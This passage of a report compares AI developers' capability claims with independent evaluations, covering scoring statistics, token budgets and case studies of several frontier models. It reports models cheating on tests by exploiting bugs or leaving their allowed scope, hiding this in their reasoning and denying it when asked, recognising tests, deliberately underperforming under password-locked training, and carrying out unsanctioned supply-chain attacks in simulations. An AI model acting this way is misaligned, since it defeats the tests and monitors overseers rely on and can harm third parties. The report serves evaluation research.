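in points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million has a g of about 6.6. The researchers counted anything below 1 as close to levelling off. In AISI's set of 71 cyber tasks, all ten models they examined were still above that rate at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

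In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI saw no levelling off among seven models released up to February 2026 on "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a corporate network. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of the five models they examined did level off on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, whereas Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. If developers published g with their scores, readers could see whether a low score reflected a weak model or a short test.

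### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator can use the same number of tokens on one long attempt or split them between several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten that shared the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Giving two models the same total number of tokens therefore doesn't fully equalize their test conditions.

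Usually, though, evaluators give each new attempt its own full budget, and the score then climbs quickly. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task has a pass@10 of

1 − (1 − 0.20)¹⁰ = 89%

Suppose one developer reports this figure and another reports that its model solves the same task 50% of the time in one attempt. The first model appears much better, although it is less than half as likely to succeed on any single attempt. Given ten attempts, the second model would solve the task at least once 99.9% of the time.

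If a report gives a model's average score over many tasks, a reader can't convert it to pass@10 with the same formula. Consider two models that both average 20%:

- The first has a 20% chance on every task. Its pass@10 is 89%.
- The second has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. It solves nearly all of the first half within ten attempts and none of the second, so its pass@10 is about 50%.

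An average single-attempt success rate of 20% is compatible with any pass@10 between 20% and 89%. Pass@10 is 20% if the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, and 89% if every task is equally hard for it.

Converting a score from several attempts to one is just as uncertain. According to the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. If the attempts were independent, the model's average in a single attempt could be from about 70% to 99.2%. Another model that scored 85% in one attempt might therefore be better or worse than Astra.

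The more relevant number depends on the threat. An attacker looking for a flaw in a copy of some software can easily try again, so pass@k is a reasonable measure. The single-attempt rate is more relevant when the attacker is inside a defended network and may be discovered after one failure.

#### Knowing whether an answer was right

Evaluators also have to decide what to tell a model between submissions. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 points when the harness told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it didn't. On FrontierMath, the difference was about 2 points and not statistically significant.

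Hackers usually find out whether an exploit has worked, so instant feedback is realistic in many cyber tests. But someone following a model's advice on a laboratory procedure may learn only much later that it was wrong, so a biology test with instant feedback would probably overstate how much the model could help them.

The researchers also gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later changed its answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

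### Chance and per-task results

Even under identical conditions, a small test can't separate two similar models. Suppose two firms each give their model one attempt at 40 tasks, the size of the full Cybench set, and both models solve about half. Each score then has a 95% margin of error of about 15.5 points. If the two scores are independent, the margin for the difference between them is larger:

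If two firms each test a model on 40 tasks, and each score has a margin of error of 15.5 percentage points, the margin of error for the difference between the scores is √(15.5² + 15.5²) ≈ 22 points. One model could solve 24 of the tasks and the other 16, and the 20-point gap could still be due to chance. To detect a gap of 5 points, each firm would need almost 800 tasks.

Time horizon estimates also have wide margins of error. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

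Readers could detect smaller differences if developers published the result for each task. When two models attempt the same tasks, those that both solve or both fail reveal nothing about which is better, so a paired comparison uses only the tasks on which they differ. In both of the following cases, model A solves 22 of 40 tasks and model B solves 16:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve the task | 16 | 11 |
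| Only model A solves it | 6 | 11 |
| Only model B solves it | 0 | 5 |
| Neither solves it | 18 | 13 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good | 3% | 21% |

Case 1 is fairly good evidence that A is better, while case 2 could easily be luck. The published totals would be identical.

Taylor, Black and colleagues used a paired test of this kind in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). They compared the results of models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, with and without that password. To count as underperforming, a model had to score at least 10 points higher with the password, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. If they had treated the two scores as independent, a 10-point difference on 100 questions would have been within chance variation for scores near 50%.

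Per-task results would also solve the conversion problem with pass@k. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, an estimate of its pass@k on that task, for any k up to n, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, for example, the estimated pass@5 is 78%. A reader could apply this to every task in two firms' reports and average the results at the same k. If one firm had left out some tasks, as Anthropic did with Cybench, the reader could also restrict the comparison to those that both had run.

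AISI found that newer models have higher average scores than their predecessors but do worse on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the task set. A claim that a new model is at least as capable as an old one may therefore be false for the particular skill that worries an evaluator. Developers could publish each task's result under a number, without revealing any dangerous questions. But per-task results wouldn't remove the effects of different harnesses or budgets.

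### How evaluators count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of test runs. The estimates differed only in how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task prohibited.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
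|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. Without cheating, it succeeds four times and fails three times. In the other three attempts, it gets the answer by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

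The effect on Sol's time horizon was much larger, partly because METR had no data left for some of the most informative long tasks after it discarded attempts that involved cheating. Those tasks count as complete failures under one scoring rule and as strong evidence of ability under another. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. An estimate of 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the longest tasks.

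Sol's rank also depends on whether cheating counts as failure or success. Transformer reports that when cheating counted as failure, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, METR's estimate for Sol would be far above the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable.

METR's usual rule gives a model no credit for a task on which it cheats, which is sensible because cheating doesn't show that the model can do the work. But the model may have been able to solve the task honestly, so the rule could understate the ability of a model that cheats often by more than that of one that rarely does. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend for its view that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

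#### How often models cheat

AISI examined attempted cheating in its own cyber tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. Its tasks require hacking, but only within a defined scope. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside that scope or broke an explicit rule, and it used another AI model to review the records of each run. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart:

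| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the reviewing model may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks cheating depends on the details of each model's training as well as its ability.

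The rates put a rough limit on how much detected cheating could distort a comparison on these tasks. If every cheating attempt had turned a failure into a success unnoticed, GPT-5.4's success rate would have been about 14 points too high and Mythos Preview's about 8 points too high, so the gap between them would have been off by about 6 points. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge the published results include no successful cheating. A score from a developer that checked less carefully would not be comparable with AISI's, even on the same tasks.

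Checks that take less effort miss a lot of cheating. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning was not enough either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40%.

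Test conditions can affect how often a model cheats. METR believes the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of its tasks influence the rate. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit loopholes more often at higher reasoning effort, though the effect's size varies substantially between models. An evaluator that raises the effort to draw out a model's full ability may therefore need to check more carefully for cheating.

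### Training on similar tasks

A model can also score too high without breaking any rule during the test, because it saw some of the questions in training. Suppose it has memorised the answers to a share s of the tasks and would solve a share p of the others. Its score is then

s + (1 − s) × p

A model that would solve 40% of a test without having seen the answers scores 52% if it has memorised a fifth of them. It then appears to be 12 points better than an equally able model that has never seen the test.

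Evidence on how often models are trained on test tasks is limited, since outsiders rarely know what a developer used for training. One approach is to compare scores on public tasks with scores on restricted ones. In ARC Prize's official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set used for the leaderboard. Training on the public games could explain the gap, but the public games may also be easier.

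McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems. The study used only 12 of these problems, so one memorised answer would add more than 8 percentage points to a model's score. This makes the FrontierMath result weaker evidence of how much newer models gain from larger budgets.

Training on similar tasks is harder to assess than training on the test tasks themselves, because a model that has practised on thousands of hacking exercises may be better at hacking. The score becomes misleading if the practice helps mainly with the format of the test, for example by teaching the model where evaluators tend to put the hidden text. Evaluators can look for both problems by adding new tasks after training ends and comparing scores on old and new tasks of similar difficulty.

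### Test recognition

Many models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. It measured their accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so a model that guesses gets 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

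Estimates of how well models recognise tests also depend on test conditions. Li and colleagues found that differences between the models that produced the real records accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like those records seemed. Mixing records from different models could change the ranking of the models under test. A set of questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another and understate its ability to recognise tests.

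The study measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, researchers changed how strongly models represented being in a test, and the resulting shifts in safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open reasoning models' answers. Often, models that mention being tested behave more safely.

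Most of this evidence concerns behaviour, so it is more relevant to tests of refusals than to tests of skill. A model that refuses more often when a prompt looks like a test would get a lower post-mitigation score than its behaviour in ordinary use justifies. This problem should be smaller for a pre-mitigation version that almost never refuses.

Recognising a test can also raise a score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and got around the test by using the reasoning ability it was meant to measure.

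Evaluators also can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The models' internal activity distinguished test questions from ordinary ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. The strength of the internal signal for a question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

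### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform on it. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to. This finding does not show that they would do so unprompted.

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators would notice when a model underperforms. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify them. After 160 hours studying the models' answers and internal activity, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three that were not underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission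 to train the models, it classified two correctly.

The experiment included only five models in its main round, some of them trained to underperform, so it doesn't indicate how common sandbagging is. But it shows that a low score and a clean-looking transcript are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this before relying on a low score. But the training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so scores from models with and without it should not be compared. Outside evaluators can do this only if the developer lets them train the model.

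## Developers' estimates beside independent estimates of the same models

The most direct check on a developer's estimate is an independent estimate of the same model. Few models have published estimates of both kinds, and the two often measure different skills.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese firm DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 Pro model, so outsiders can run it on their own computers. CAISI (2026) ran it in April and compared its results with DeepSeek's. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

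CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a simple form of item response theory. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves 40% of the time, these scores imply a success rate of about 67% for Opus 4.6 and 89% for GPT-5.5.

The scores on individual benchmarks help explain why DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed:

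| Benchmark | Subject | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
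| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro matches or slightly beats Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the last three benchmarks, which DeepSeek's report did not include. Readers of that report could therefore overestimate the model even if every number in it is correct. CAISI checked DeepSeek's own score on only one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result.

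DeepSeek may have picked the benchmarks that suited its model, or V4 Pro may have been trained on some public questions. CAISI's results fit both explanations. PortBench is private and outsiders have had little access to the ARC-AGI-2 questions, so training on the answers is unlikely to have helped any model on either benchmark. The hacking score is the least certain of the three, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

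A second institute, UK AISI, found that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro trails the best models by two months, AISI by four to seven, and CAISI by eight. AISI measured only hacking, while CAISI gave hacking a fifth of the weight, so the two institutes do not necessarily contradict each other. Treating either figure as the independent estimate would obscure how much it depends on the choice of tasks.

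### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In its model card, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot compared the model with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and others. K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA-Diamond, the same as GPT-5.5 and within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of K3's hacking skills. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. The most capable US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Their average score was 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage.

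On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two strongest models. With so few attempts, one success against six is only borderline evidence of a difference (p = 0.06 by Fisher's exact test, explained below). The average steps and the ExploitBench results are stronger evidence that K3 is behind.

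Moonshot's science score and the institutes' hacking scores measure different things, so they can't contradict each other. But treating the science score as a guide to overall ability could mislead readers, because K3, like V4 Pro, is close to the leading models on public science questions and well behind them on long hacking tasks.

The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the US models' safeguards but do not report doing the same for K3. Any difference probably had little effect, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

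Irregular later ran its own copy of the model, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong performance on well-defined tasks such as forging certificates and corrupting a program's memory. This is compatible with the institutes' result, because a model can handle the individual steps of an attack and still fail to chain 32 of them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

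Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as exceptionally good at finding bugs that others had missed, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. UK AISI tested a broader set of skills in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step test "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

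AISI's results support Anthropic's general claim that Mythos Preview is unusually capable, but they don't test the specific claim about overlooked bugs, since experts planted the weaknesses in the range. Nor do they set an upper limit on the model's capability. The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, and AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's summary of AISI's findings, that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks on its own, is stronger than AISI's own conclusion.

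#### Two checkpoints, ten attempts each

Shah (2026) writes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer checkpoint AISI reported on in May succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which looks like a doubling of ability within weeks.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the probability that exactly k of the 9 successes belonged to the earlier checkpoint would be

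P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding the probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 18.5%. An equally uneven split in favour of the earlier checkpoint is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. Two identical models would differ by this much more than a third of the time.

The range results therefore aren't enough to distinguish the two checkpoints, or to distinguish the newer one from GPT-5.5, which also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

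The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for the difference is 0.21. Both results suggest real improvement, though neither is convincing alone. With ten attempts, it would be just as hard to support a developer's claim that a new version is no more dangerous than the last.

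### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI based its Critical cyber rating for Astra partly on attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra worked at the highest reasoning effort with web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents that work on parts of the task). OpenAI's experts supervised the runs but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took at most 12 hours.

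Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, Elite.

Hardened targets are central to OpenAI's definition of Critical, so this looks like a serious disagreement. It could easily come from the test conditions. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access and doesn't report using dozens of subagents. Seven challenges are also very few. A model that could solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time:

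(1 − 0.35)⁷ ≈ 0.05

Irregular's difficulty groups are also only a rough guide, because it assigned them in advance. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones. The results are compatible with OpenAI's rating, though they suggest that Astra needs a great deal of time and computing power to succeed against hardened targets. OpenAI included Irregular's negative finding in its system card, so anyone who read only that document would have known about it.

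OpenAI and AISI reached opposite conclusions about how Astra behaves compared with older models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour. UK AISI found that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on.)

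Both findings can be true, since a model could misbehave less in everyday coding but more during a hacking exercise, where it has both the opportunity and a reason to attack something out of scope. Neither result measures ability, but they are relevant to self-reported estimates because a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have ranked the two models in the opposite order for the situation AISI tested.

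#### Biology results with and without refusals

SecureBio also tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio has obtained so far, but did slightly worse than Sol on two other biology tests. These figures exclude questions that Astra refused to answer.

OpenAI published both kinds of score for one of its own biology tests, TroubleshootingBench. Astra got 48.4% of all the questions right, and 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply excludes refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of them:

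1 − 48.4 / 63.5 ≈ 0.24

The reporting rule alone accounts for a 15-point difference. Someone who compared SecureBio's adjusted scores with a developer's unadjusted ones could mistake this difference for a disagreement. The adjusted score estimates ability better, as long as the refused questions are about as hard as the others. If Astra mostly refused the hard ones, the adjusted score would be too high.

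### An older pair from AI research tests

In early 2025 Anthropic ran part of METR's RE-Bench on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on its predecessor, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model scored 0.24 and the older one 0.21. METR had previously got 0.51 from the older model on the same part of the test. Anthropic noted that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores".

The 0.30 gap between the two evaluators was ten times the 0.03 gap between the two models. Because Anthropic had tested both models, its scores could still show that the new one was slightly better than the old one, though not that either was weak at AI research. Both models are now obsolete, but this remains one of the few cases where a developer and an outside evaluator published scores for the same model on the same tasks.

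### The estimates side by side

| Model | Developer's estimate | Outside estimate | Known differences in conditions | Direction of the gap | Same thing measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA-Diamond | The score CAISI reproduced | 90% (CAISI) | None known; CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends | No gap | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | Level with models two months old | Level with a model eight months old (CAISI) | Different benchmarks, some of them private | Developer higher | No |
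| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, part of RE-Bench (history) | 0.21 | 0.51 (METR) | Different elicitation | Developer lower | Nearly |
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% on GPQA-Diamond, close to the best US models | 32% on ExploitBench, far behind them (UK AISI and CAISI) | Science questions against hacking tasks | Developer's figure more flattering | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Exceptionally good at finding overlooked bugs | 3 of 10 simulated network attacks completed (UK AISI) | Bug-finding against a full attack on an undefended network | None clear | No |
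| GPT-6 Astra, hardened targets | Broke into a browser and an operating system | No success against fully hardened targets (Irregular) | Web access and up to 64 subagents against no public internet | Developer higher | Partly |
| GPT-6 Astra, staying in scope | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Worse than previous OpenAI models (UK AISI) | Mostly coding tasks against simulated attacks | Developer's more reassuring | No, and it concerns behaviour |

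### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that concerns automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and unhelpfully framed questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

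The survey's small size is probably a bigger problem than the miscounted answer. If 20 employees were asked whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all said no, the share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With only 19 real answers, that limit would rise only to about 15%. Anthropic would have learned little even from a perfect count, and METR's objection about calibration would remain however many people Anthropic asked.

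METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Much of this evidence appeared after Anthropic released the model, so Anthropic could not have used it in its release decision.

METR (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak. METR was more confident in the risk estimate because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

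Anthropic revised its text in response to both reviews. METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one. It also reviewed planned changes to the research section. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the updated text, still finds that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion.

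In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

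In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. To find out whether an attacker could train the model to reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cyber, OpenAI tried to do so itself. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

METR's main concern was ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so ProtocolQA seemed likely to decide whether a model counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test more thoroughly and to train gpt-oss on more similar material. OpenAI added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data. It also fixed faults in an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had inflated models' scores, and retested all the models.

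More relevant training should raise a dangerous-capability score, but correcting the test lowered it. An outside review can therefore make an estimate more accurate without raising it.

METR considered OpenAI to have implemented five of its six urgent recommendations, all except the request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically whether a model reaches High, and later said it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. METR could therefore confirm that OpenAI had made a reasonable effort to draw out the model's abilities, but not that the results justified OpenAI's verdict.

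METR's review did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between a draft and the published paper. The affected passage concerned the criteria for High, the one urgent point on which METR remained dissatisfied.

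### Incentives

Developers have a reason to understate danger, because a higher reported level can require costly safeguards or delay a release. They also have a reason to overstate ability, because capable models attract customers. These incentives conflict for hacking skill. A high ExploitBench score is evidence of danger, but OpenAI also put Astra's score at the top of its launch announcement.

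The difference between the two DeepSeek estimates is consistent with the developer's incentive to advertise. A developer can make its model look better without falsifying anything, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model is level with its rival on average across 20 benchmarks, but its lead on each varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. If its developer publishes only the ten best results, the model will appear to lead by about 8 points. CAISI avoided this problem by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results.

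These pairs offer less evidence that an incentive to understate danger affects developers' estimates. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating although Irregular's results were less alarming, and it announced that it could not rule out this level the day after reaching that conclusion. The rating also obliged OpenAI to tighten security and restrict access, which a firm interested only in the publicity of having a critically capable model would have wanted to avoid. An incentive to understate danger could explain Anthropic's low RE-Bench scores, but so could poor elicitation.

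Outside evaluators have their own incentives. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, calls CAISI key to its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the White House directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI has found the Chinese models behind the best US models each time, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. These results don't by themselves show bias, since an unbiased evaluator would also find a lag if one existed. AISI, which has no such mandate, also found a lag, though a smaller one on cyber tasks. CAISI's finding that Chinese models lag therefore seems reliable, but its estimate of eight months deserves more caution.

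Independent evaluators need developers' cooperation. METR accepts no payment for its assessments but receives access and free tokens from companies. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three, all of Chinese models, had no company involvement. An evaluator that depends on a firm for access could soften its findings, but this dependence has not stopped METR from publicly criticizing both Anthropic and OpenAI.

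### Elicitation effort

Differences in elicitation explain the gap between developers' and independent estimates in more cases than incentives do. They can also explain why the developer's estimate is sometimes lower and sometimes higher, since the evaluator who puts more effort into elicitation should get the higher score. METR got more than twice Anthropic's score on RE-Bench, while OpenAI, which gave Astra up to 64 subagents, reported successes that Irregular did not see.

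In an older and more extreme example, from 2024, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta had concluded from its low scores that the danger was absent. Those scores didn't support the conclusion, though it may have been right.

Independent evaluators can also fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. It gave models 500,000 tokens per task on that benchmark, weighted by type, and 1 million on its hacking benchmark. AISI later found that token budgets well above these produced large gains on cyber tasks. CAISI used the same harness and budgets for every model, which helps with ranking them, but its absolute scores are probably too low.

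Better elicitation would not necessarily close the gap between US models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Larger token budgets would widen it if newer US models make better use of extra tokens than V4 Pro does. CAISI could test this by rerunning the models with several token budgets.

### Outsiders' limited access

Limited access cannot explain why CAISI's overall estimate was lower than DeepSeek's. CAISI had the weights, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced its GPQA-Diamond score. This case is evidence against limited access being the main cause of the gaps between developers' and outsiders' estimates.

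Hosting probably matters more for other models, such as Kimi K3. Hosting problems limited what AISI and CAISI could run on K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and the provider's setup still affected results afterwards. An audit by Anzen Research found that some of K3's refusal and knowledge results partly reflected the provider's filters, and that its rates of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations.

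An independent estimate can also be accurate when published but describe a model that customers no longer use, whereas the developer always has the latest version. AISI's first result for Mythos Preview, for example, applied to a checkpoint that Anthropic replaced within weeks.

Outside estimates can be imprecise even when the evaluator has good access. METR worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

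### Whether the gaps run in one direction

Developers' estimates of ability were not consistently higher or lower than independent ones. The developer's estimate was higher for DeepSeek V4 Pro overall and for Astra against hardened targets, lower for the older Claude model on RE-Bench, and the same for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond. The remaining pairs of estimates compare different skills or concern behaviour rather than ability.

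This is far too little evidence to show that developers are unbiased. If a gap were equally likely to run either way, five gaps would all run the same way about 6% of the time:

2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06

Even five matching gaps would therefore fall just short of the usual standard of evidence, and here there are only three, which don't match. The selection of pairs may also be biased, because outsiders choose which models to test and some of them need the developer's permission.

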